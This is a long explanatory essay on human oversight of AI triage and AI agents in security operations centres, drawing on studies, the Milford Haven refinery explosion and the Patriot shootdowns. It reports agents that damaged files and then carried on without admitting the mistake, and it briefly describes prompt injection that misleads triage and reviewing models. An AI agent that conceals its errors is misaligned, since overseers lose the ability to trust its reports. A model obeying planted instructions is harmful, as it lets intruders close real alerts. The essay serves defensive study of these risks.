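An alert flood preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. An electrical storm that morning disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil. By the end of the morning, staff had shut down all but one unit of the associated cracking plant.

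In that last unit, a valve was closed although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid into a vessel whose normal outlet was blocked. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas. The pipes were not built to carry liquid, and about five hours after the trouble began, one broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

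HSE's later information sheet, *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), says the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the operators split them evenly, each received alarms at about 12 times the flood threshold.

HSE says that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but also that the control screens gave no overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Removing the unimportant alarms would not have corrected the false reading from the valve. A display that compared the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it might have exposed the problem. Software that sorts alerts in a SOC has the same limitation, because a sensor that an intruder has switched off sends no alerts.

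### What each step of AI triage hides

AI triage keeps the operator's queue short enough to read by processing alerts before a person sees them. It usually involves some combination of filtering, ranking, correlating, summarising and closing alerts, each of which hides some information from the operator.

**Filtering** drops alerts that are probably harmless before they reach the queue. Some filters follow fixed rules, while others learn from past alerts which features are typical of false alarms. The operator doesn't see the dropped alerts and doesn't know how many there were unless the display counts them. The count can be useful because a sudden jump from the usual 50 dropped failed-login alerts an hour to a thousand may mean that someone is guessing passwords.

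**Ranking** removes no alerts, but once the operator runs out of time, it has much the same effect as removing the lowest-ranked ones. An operator who can read only 40 of the day's 110 alerts leaves the other 70 unread, though they remain visible as a backlog. A ranked list also hides how small the differences between alerts are. The 40th and 41st may have almost the same score, but only the 40th gets read.

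**Correlating** joins alerts that seem to belong to the same attack, so that five alerts about the finance account become one case. It can file an alert under the wrong incident, and it can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, three tools may raise alerts because they all read the same login record, and the case then appears to have three independent pieces of evidence.

The order of the steps matters as well. Many intrusions leave a trail of faint signs, none of which looks important alone. Suppose there are four such alerts and the filter drops each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The software needs at least two of them to find a link, and the chance that two or more survive is

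$$1 - 0.8^4 - 4 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.18$$

Filtering alerts before correlating them leaves nothing to correlate in more than 80% of cases. A team can avoid this by correlating alerts first, but the software then has to process far more data.

**Summarising** replaces the evidence with an account of it. Kramer and colleagues tested language model summaries with 50 real incidents and 18 analysts. Their main finding, as reported in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), was that summaries written without human help often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries became more readable and consistent and took less effort. Omissions are harder to notice than errors.

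Closing an alert hides more than the other triage steps because it ends the investigation. The operator may never return to a closed alert, and the daily statistics don't distinguish wrong closures from right ones.

### Fewer alerts and unseen misses

Suppose that, in the earlier example, an AI triage system closes 90% of the false alerts and mistakenly closes 5% of the real ones, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each remaining alert. The table compares this with a team that reads every alert and a team that has no AI and only five hours to spend. It assumes that a person who reads a real alert always recognises it, and that the team limited to five hours picks its alerts at random.

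| | No AI, all alerts read | No AI, five hours available | AI triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts read | 110 | 20 | 19 |
| Time needed | 27 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Share of read alerts that are real | 9% | 9% | 48% |
| Real events missed, out of 10 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.6 |

AI triage saves 22 hours a day compared with reading every alert, but it misses six times as many real events. It still misses far fewer than a busy team that can't read everything. Under these assumptions, a system that wrongly closes 5% of real alerts misses fewer than any team that reads less than 95% of them. Vectra's figures suggest that the average team deals with about a third of its alerts.

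The case for AI triage is therefore strong where alerts would otherwise go unread, but the misses are harder to see. The team without AI ends the day with about 90 unread alerts on the screen, which might persuade a manager to hire someone. AI triage marks about 90 alerts as closed, so nothing appears outstanding.

Random checks of closed alerts find some of these misses, but slowly. In the example, one closed alert in about 183 is real. A reviewer who checks ten a day will find a mistake about once every 18 days, and in that time the system will have closed around nine real alerts. It would make sense to check more of the lowest-confidence closures and keep some random checks to catch high-confidence mistakes.

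A system built by the Chinese technology company Baidu shows how difficult it is to rule out missed threats in advance. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) had a language model write and repeatedly revise instructions for deciding which alerts to close. They accepted only instructions that missed none of the real threats in a set of 100 past alerts. If no version met that condition, the alerts would go to people. The researchers did this for four kinds of alert from a company's SOC, then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind.

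The system reached its target on the past alerts in all four cases. On the later alerts, it again caught every threat in three cases but only 80.7% in the fourth, where it would have closed almost one in five real threats. Two competing methods caught between 49% and 58% in that case.

One explanation is that attacks and business habits change. Another is that the sets contained few threats to learn from, in one case only eight. Even a system that misses 31% of threats has a 5% chance of catching eight out of eight. If a system makes no mistakes on $n$ independent threats, one can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below

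$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a team would need to test about 300 real threats without a miss. Few teams have that many recent examples of one kind of attack.

Chen and colleagues also treated the analysts' own decisions as the correct answers. If analysts are used to dismissing a kind of alert, a system trained this way will learn to dismiss it too, and those dismissals will be scored as correct in the test. The design does include random checks after deployment, and the system rewrites its instructions after a single missed threat.

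The 5% in the table is an average, and an intruder has no reason to behave like the average case. An intruder who learns which alerts the software closes can try to trigger only those. Intruders can also use prompt injection, which means planting text in a file name or command that the language model then treats as an instruction. For example, text saying that a maintenance team has approved the activity may mislead the model, but it would not affect a rule that only counts failed logins.

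### What happens in working SOCs

There is little evidence on how these systems perform in daily use. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for sorting and investigating alerts. Only a small number took place in a working SOC, and most of the rest used public test data or simulations.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they handed over more work to the models, they worried less about false alarms and more about real attacks that people would miss by relying on them too much.

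The participants were still willing to adopt the technology, and said that competition left them little choice. These are the opinions of 25 people who had all used language models before, so the sample excludes anyone who had avoided them. Thurner and colleagues deliberately left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed participants, but participants kept bringing it up themselves.

Records of use show similar caution. Singh and colleagues, in *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a security services firm sent to GPT-4 over ten months. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysts mostly asked for help understanding technical data and wording messages, and made the decisions themselves. Thurner and colleagues add that 31% of the queries were about what a command does. The analysts averaged fewer than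 seven queries each per month, so they probably did not consult the model about most of their alerts. The study covers one firm and a chatbot that responds only when asked, which is very different from eight agents that investigate on their own.

In a study by Banstola and colleagues, two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's SOC for about 14 months and built an AI agent there. The agent reads an alert, searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It can only read data, so a failed investigation wastes time but changes nothing on the network.

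A small group of experienced analysts could use the agent on real alerts during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, they reused its output in the report that closed the alert. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. Banstola and colleagues attribute the high rate of reuse mainly to how easily analysts could check the results. The agent laid out its evidence in the same form as a manual report, and later versions added screenshots of the web pages it had consulted.

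These figures are probably better than a typical SOC could expect. Use was voluntary, the agent's designers were available to help, and the estimate of time saved compares recorded times with analysts' recollection of how long manual work takes. Reuse shows only that analysts accepted the reports. Analysts who adapted the agent's instructions to their own habits became more comfortable trusting it, but this may be because it had become more accurate or only because it had become more familiar.

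Hahn and colleagues seem to have had a similar experience at a multinational company, where two doctoral students spent six months developing AI tools with the security team and sceptical staff became regular users. But the two projects share two senior authors and a method, so the second is not fully independent evidence for the first.

Early evidence comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of its own product, Security Copilot, with novice analysts. Random assignment removes some of the doubts that arise when people choose whether to use the tool. Hahn and colleagues object that Microsoft's evaluations of the product provide little evidence of how it changes the way individual analysts work and make decisions. Novices may also benefit from help that an experienced operator doesn't need.

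Missed attacks are hard to count in a live SOC because nobody knows how many attacks there were. A constructed test avoids that problem. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 229 questions about 25 real attack scenarios, and on a separate set of 135 alerts to sort into true and false. The scenarios came from websites that train junior analysts, and each model worked as an agent that could run forensic tools.

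Questions on training sites often give away part of the answer. One question was which address had carried out a port scan, a search for openings in a network. Jajodia and colleagues changed it to whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, where the scan came from. They also reworded the scenarios and renamed the files, because the published solutions might have been in the models' training data.

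Newer models did significantly better than older ones, especially on the harder tasks, but still had considerable room for improvement. The strongest models the researchers name, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do. However, the test was easier than a real incident because the models had complete, undamaged evidence and questions that indicated what to look for. In practice, an intruder may delete logs, and an operator has to think of the questions.

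### Routing alerts by the operator's capacity

Most triage systems decide whether to show an alert based only on the alert itself. An alert just above the threshold reaches the operator whether they are idle or on the phone with three agents waiting. Conklin and colleagues propose that the system also consider the operator's capacity. This is a form of adaptive automation, but the system estimates workload from the operator's surroundings, so nobody has to wear a sensor.

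One example is a submarine sailor who helps run the combat system and also watches a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand computers and other devices. The sailor can fix some of the problems it flags, but others have to wait for a shipyard. Some alerts come from how the system was installed and will never go away. The sailor learns to ignore the whole display.

The submarine already records data that say something about how busy its crew is. The proposed rules set the workload to high if there is a torpedo in the water, for instance, or if the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. A separate estimate, called exposure, rises when the submarine is exchanging data with the outside, since an attack could then come in. The two can move in opposite directions:

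| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Low workload** | Deep, quiet transit: the sailor reviews more alerts in person | Routine communications: the system shows more alerts |
| **High workload** | Evading a torpedo with no outside connection: the system holds back low-value alerts | The importance of the alert decides, along with whether the crew can reach help |

The system then chooses how much review each alert gets. It can handle the alert itself and log it, show the sailor the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a review of all of the reasoning, or pass the alert to specialists on shore. The last option is unavailable when the submarine cannot communicate. As capacity falls, fewer alerts reach the sailor, and those that do are shorter.

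Conklin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this quiets the display at the most dangerous moments. For example, a submarine's crew is busy in a crowded strait, where an intrusion would also do the most damage. The researchers answer that a high workload holds back only low-value alerts, and that high exposure lowers the threshold for showing an alert however busy the crew is.

The reply deals with only part of the problem. It depends on the software recognizing low-value alerts, but AI triage misses real attacks that have low risk scores. Exposure also depends on current connections, so harmful software that came aboard weeks earlier could become active when exposure is low and the crew is busiest. The proposal lists the deciding factors for when workload and exposure are both high, but gives no rule for weighing them.

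The paper is also inconsistent about whether the workload estimate uses alert volume. Its table of rules excludes the volume of non-cyber alerts because an attacker might influence it, but its description of the system includes "the alert volume itself". If the system did use alert volume, an intruder could set off hundreds of harmless alerts to make the operator seem overloaded, and the system would then show the operator less.

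Nobody has tested the proposal. Its central claim, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis, is that data about the surroundings can predict when people review alerts less well. They say that the thresholds still need calibration, and that the proposal reduces to ordinary routing by risk if the surroundings add nothing to the model's own confidence. A test could have operators review the same alerts in calm and busy conditions and see whether the estimate predicts their mistakes.

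As safeguards, the proposed system keeps every alert it has handled alone so that someone can check its decisions later. It also regularly makes the operator review some of these alerts, to counter automation bias, the habit of following a recommendation without looking for evidence. These reviews also take up attention, but if the system schedules them only in quiet periods, they will reveal little about the alerts it hides from the operator in busy ones.

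A SOC on land could estimate workload from the number of open cases, the hours since the shift began and whether the operator is on a call. It could also start with a simpler method from refineries, where operators can shelve an alarm, hiding it until a time limit expires. The international standard for alarm systems, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), has separate sections on displays for shelved alarms, out-of-service alarms and alarms suppressed by design. On the night shift, the operator could shelve minor findings for ten minutes before phoning the owner of the finance account, and alerts about the payments server and the password store would still come through.

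## Checking and approving what the AI proposes

After an alert passes triage, an agent usually proposes an action, such as isolating a laptop or suspending an account. The operator must then judge whether the proposal is right, often while other proposals wait. Operators misjudge proposals for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

### Why people fail to check

Automation complacency is a failure to look at what the automation is monitoring. In 1993 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel, and catch any engine faults that the monitoring software missed. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the engines did well in both conditions. This means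 people could see the faults, but when they had other work to do, they gave less attention to the display that seemed to need it least.

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues tested automation bias, the habit of following a recommendation without looking for evidence. Students flew a simulated mission using gauges they knew were always right. Some also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, about two in three students took it. The missed events could reflect complacency as much as bias, but the wrong actions are clearer evidence of bias because the recommendation was the only reason to take them.

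An operator can also look at the right evidence and still be unable to judge it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make route decisions with an expert system that automated more of the task for some participants than for others. When the system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide on their own. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the other participants but understood them less well.

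That loss appeared within a single session. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described a slower loss in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to take over when the automation fails, which is the hardest part of the job. The operators get little practice in between, so their skill fades. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes a decision because it is faster or better than a person, that person cannot check the decision properly in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

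| | On the night shift | What may help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator doesn't open an agent's evidence because its last 50 findings held up | Fewer competing tasks, and a record of the agent's past mistakes | A better explanation that nobody opens |
| Bias | The operator reads "isolate the server" and never looks for the finance team's note about a late payment run | Seeing the evidence before the recommendation | More time, if the operator spends it rereading the recommendation |
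| Out of the loop | The operator opens the login records but can't tell a payment run from an intruder | Regular practice by hand, and following the incident from its start | A louder alarm |

### How the harm grows with automation

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to find out whether more automation makes these losses worse. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the degrees and measured how well the ranking matched people's results, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

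$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which more automation went with a higher score and $D$ is the number in which it went with a lower one. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

While the automation worked, the average tau for performance was 0.51, so more automation gave better results in roughly three pairs out of four. After the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, so more automation gave worse results in about two pairs out of three. Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (average tau −0.29). Workload seemed to fall, but by too little to rule out chance.

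Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and their results differed. Some found no loss, and one found that people coped best after a moderate amount of automation. Tau gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so a manager can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how much worse an operator will perform.

Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The paper's most useful finding is that the losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. On the night shift, an agent that groups the finance account's sessions and explains how they connect is only analysing information, which is safer. If it also recommends isolating the payments server, it is choosing the action, even though the operator still makes the final decision.

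Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should build up design principles from observation instead. An incident with eight agents and a live intruder is complex enough for their objection to apply. The meta-analysis is still a good reason to test an operator's performance separately on nights when the agents are wrong, because the average over all nights will mostly reflect the nights when they are right.

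### Approval and veto

If an agent does choose the action, the operator can have a say by approving it beforehand or by vetoing it during a countdown.

To approve an action, an operator needs a reason to think it is right, while vetoing one takes a reason to think it is wrong and enough confidence to contradict the system before the countdown ends. An operator who is still undecided does nothing. If the AI has proposed taking a server offline, the server then stays connected when the action requires approval, but goes offline when the action proceeds unless vetoed.

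The same happens when the operator is busy. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, $H_w$ the harm from a wrong action and $H_d$ the harm from failing to take a right one in time. If the operator never gets to the request, the expected harm is $(1-p)H_d$ under approval and $pH_w$ under a veto. The veto is therefore the safer default when

$$p H_w < (1-p) H_d$$

For an agent that is wrong one time in ten, this holds as long as a wrong action does less than nine times as much harm as a missed one. Isolating a laptop will nearly always meet that condition, but isolating the payments server on the night payments go out may not.

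This covers only requests that nobody answers, but an operator with a growing queue can also answer without reading. The quickest way to clear the queue is to approve every request under an approval system, or to do nothing under a veto system. Approving without reading delays the action without checking it. The agent proceeds in both cases, but the approval leaves a record that a person agreed. That record matters in the half of organisations where, according to ISC2's survey, the human decision-maker is held accountable for a wrong AI recommendation.

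Requiring human approval is therefore likely to delay containment and lead people to approve proposals they haven't read. If the AI instead acts unless someone vetoes it, wrongful containment is likely, much like the mistaken strikes that operators failed to veto in the drone experiment.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence is the usual example of work in which a person must stop a machine within moments. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third case, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter, and the pilot fired on the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets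 destroyed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the incidents. Its full report is classified, according to SpaceNews, and only a summary is public. The board judged the Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board also said the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise" and that it could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

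Some cases may not have involved a veto. Hawley and colleagues describe crews monitoring a fully automatic system, which would give the operator a veto. But the AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), has an entry on the American aircraft whose title describes a misclassification that killed the pilot "Upon Approval to Fire". If that is accurate, a person approved a wrong recommendation.

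The British aircraft, a Tornado, is the better documented case. FlightGlobal reports that the Royal Air Force's investigation found a major cause was an unnoticed failure of the equipment that identifies the aircraft as friendly. It also found serious shortcomings at the Patriot battery. Important parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so it worked in "autonomous mode", which here appears to mean cut off from the wider network rather than firing without a person. The system then misclassified the aircraft.

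A Patriot operator sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew needed other evidence to reject a wrong icon. The aircraft's identification signal would have provided some, and the missing communications link might have too. Without either, a few more seconds might not have helped much.

The crews' training made it even harder for them to doubt the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled the batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". This is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, though the choice of training probably caused it as much as the automation did. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns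 to a mix of human and machine failures.

An operator with 30 seconds to stop an agent from isolating the payments server may be unable to check the decision if the only evidence on the screen is the agent's own summary. A link to the raw login record, or a note from the finance team, would give the operator something to compare the summary with.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

User approval is now the usual safeguard for AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions as the agent works. Most of the evidence on how people respond to these requests comes from software development, where one task can produce dozens of them.

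Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to underreport their own carelessness in surveys, so it is probably more common than these figures suggest. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

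About three in four of the same practitioners check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. These habits would help an operator if the prompt made it obvious that an action was destructive or out of place.

Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that nobody reads the prompts, though writers on approval fatigue often quote it as proof. Suppose that 2% of requests are harmful. A user who refuses all of those and 5% of the harmless ones approves about 93% of requests. So does a user who refuses 7% at random, but that user lets through 93% of the harmful ones. To tell the two apart, a team has to know which requests were harmful.

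In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that would let them. Missing or poorly informed user review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action (a few reports fall into both groups). A prompt typically shows a command, so if the command runs a script, the user approves whatever the script does without seeing its contents.

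Public reports over-represent disasters, and nobody knows how many approvals went well, so these counts don't measure how often approval fails. But in those 31 cases, more careful reading would not have been enough. An operator also can't count on an agent to admit a mistake afterwards. In 68% of the cases where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

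Zhong and colleagues propose that users approve an agent's changes at the end of a task. Their file system holds the changes in a separate area, where the user can see which files changed before making them permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. A security team could use this for changes to settings or detection rules. But the file system can't delay the effects of isolating a server, and a later review can't undo an agent's access to a secret it has already read.

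### Asking less often

If people tire of prompts, it seems natural to let them state their wishes once in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

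One group approved every action. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the person. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
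| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who set rules had the weakest protection. They were significantly less protected than people who approved every action, but the difference from the model's review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules themselves did little harm, because only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead ran automatically under "allow". In the other 133 cases, the rule was "ask" and the person approved the action.

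Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still faced most decisions at the moment they had hoped to avoid. The reason they then approved so many prompts is less clear. Some of the strictest people had chosen "never" and so no longer received prompts, which raises the approval rate among the rest. But that can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

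The second column is more surprising, because people whose prompts the model filtered approved the unrequested actions about as often as people who had to answer all 18 prompts. The model had removed eight routine prompts and passed on all seven unrequested actions, as a good filter should, but seeing fewer prompts did not make people more careful with those that remained. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, however, so a filter might help more over a whole shift. The participants also risked nothing of their own, and Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment.

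All three groups reported a high sense of control, so a team that asks its operators whether they feel in control will learn little about whether they are stopping the right actions.

### Showing the consequence

Some requests look harmless unless the operator knows what came before. For example, an agent may ask to send an approved auditor a file it built from records that the user had said must stay inside the company. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, compared four prompts for such cases. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

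| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, but the final one connected them by stating that the attachment came from the restricted records and would go to the auditor. People approved fewer unsafe requests with the final prompt and decided about five seconds faster. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower, but the plausible range ran from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the benefit of the statement itself remains unproven. Hossain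 and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

Real operators would probably do worse than these volunteers. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so suspicion helped the volunteers. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, an operator has much less reason to suspect any given request.

The decision times matter as much as the error rates. With the short description, the median decision took 16 seconds, which fits within a 30-second countdown, but people got more than half of the unsafe requests wrong. With the consequence statement, the median was over 30 seconds, and at that pace eight requests would take more than four minutes. A team that wants informed decisions therefore has to allow more than 30 seconds per request or prepare the operator before the request arrives.

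### Explanations under time pressure

An operator who has less than a minute may need only a short explanation from the agent. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. During triage, the analysts wanted a short reason for the alert, the main indicators and a clear next step. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." At that stage, they had little interest in charts of how much each feature contributed to the model's score. People who investigate an incident in depth wanted more, such as a timeline across several systems.

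They also wanted reasons that referred to their own organisation. A 92% confidence score meant little to one manager without an explanation of what had produced it. For the finance account, "92% likely malicious" is less useful than "first login from this address, while the owner's laptop is active at home".

Rastogi and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations participants preferred led to better decisions. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence, so a persuasive explanation can raise approval of wrong proposals along with right ones. The preference for a clear next step also conflicts with the meta-analysis, in which harm became more likely once automation began to choose the action.

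Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased overreliance unless they made the answer easier to check. This suggests that an explanation given during an incident should let the operator confirm its main claim in a few seconds. A useful request for the payments server might read: "A finance account opened an administrator session at 02:31 from a new address. The login record is here. This would be legitimate if finance scheduled a late run." The operator can open the record and compare the last sentence with what they already know. The recommended action can appear below the explanation.

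### Making people think first

A stronger measure is to make the operator commit to a view before the recommendation appears. The first answer a person sees tends to sway their judgement, and committing beforehand weakens this effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this measure, along with asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures of this kind reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, although participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

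How long writing down a first opinion takes during an incident is unknown, but even a small delay would make requests wait much longer. If it adds 15 seconds to every request from the eight agents on a calm night, then by the queue formula utilisation rises from 60% to 80% and the average wait rises from 68 seconds to four minutes.

If the operator writes a first opinion for only one request in ten, the average wait rises by less than ten seconds. It makes sense to reserve this step for actions that are hard to undo and not due within seconds. The operator can also do some of the thinking before the countdown starts. For example, once the finance account shows up on a second laptop, the operator can take a few seconds to write a note such as "cut off the server only if the session has administrator rights."

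### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, the person has fewer occasions to look for evidence or practise the task, and slowly loses the abilities that oversight requires. They add that the decline could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage questions.

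This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. The studies it cites are better evidence for lapses of attention than for a lasting loss of skill. Some of them have little to do with incident response, such as an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Nobody appears to have followed SOC analysts long enough to see whether their judgement declines. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

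One reply is that people check less because checking often isn't worth it. Suppose that an agent is wrong with probability $e$, that a check catches a mistake with probability $d$, and that a mistake costs $H$. A check that costs $c$ pays for itself only if

$$e \, d \, H > c$$

If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a check catches half of its mistakes, 1% of checks will catch a mistake. If an employee loses 20 minutes when their laptop is wrongly isolated, checking that decision saves 12 seconds on average, so a one-minute check isn't worth doing. If wrongly isolating the payments server means eight hours of lost work, the same check saves almost five minutes on average.

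Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me* and found that these users checked its output less when the stakes were low, time was short or the system had done well before. Some did this knowingly, while others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

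The calculation is only as accurate as the operator's estimate of $e$, which comes from the mistakes they have noticed. Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people worked with a coding agent. Participants readily recognised faulty work when a test visibly failed, but when defects caused no visible failure, they often missed them and still felt highly confident. An operator who never learns of such mistakes will underestimate $e$ and check too little, even if they reason sensibly. An intruder can also make $e$ much higher during an incident than it was before.

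Mitchell and colleagues answer a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a plan. The distinction is fair, but it shows that adapting to agents is harder rather than impossible.

The reply about low stakes is a better answer to complacency than to the loss of skill. An operator who has chosen not to check laptop isolations can start again tomorrow, but one who hasn't read a raw login record for a year can't recover that ability at 02:40, however high the stakes. The two sides therefore agree that an operator can safely skip many checks, as long as some other part of the job keeps them in practice.

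### Letting software review the routine requests

The other reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that a second AI system can take over routine approvals. Wang and colleagues argue against relying on this because a reviewing model has to infer what the user wants from instructions that are often vague, and it lacks facts that were never written down, such as what the finance team said in a phone call. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that reviews its actions. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 products they examined left the decision about safety to a language model alone. Yan notes, however, that Claude Code now has a mode in which a model reviews actions automatically, alongside fixed rules.

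Reviewers are less exposed to this danger if they don't depend on the agent's account. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' consequence statements records what the agent actually did and traces where each file came from. In a separate test without human participants, it detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%, with slight disruption to legitimate work.

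If the software instead passes suspicious requests to a person, some of the harm returns. Let $m$ be the share of unsafe requests that the software misses and $u$ the share of the remainder that the person approves. The total that gets through is

$$m + (1 - m)u$$

With Hossain and colleagues' figures, $m$ is 11% and $u$ is at best 24%, so about a third of unsafe requests get through, compared with 11% if the software blocks everything it detects. This is only a rough estimate because the values of $m$ and $u$ come from different tests. Similarly, in Yan's experiment, the model missed none of the seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them.

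The system should therefore probably refuse a request that clearly breaks a limit without asking the operator. The operator adds most when the answer depends on something the software can't know. On the night shift, a reviewing model could approve log searches and refuse any copying of the password store without asking anyone. It should leave decisions about the payments server to the operator, who may have spoken to the finance team an hour ago.

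## Deciding in advance what the machine may do alone

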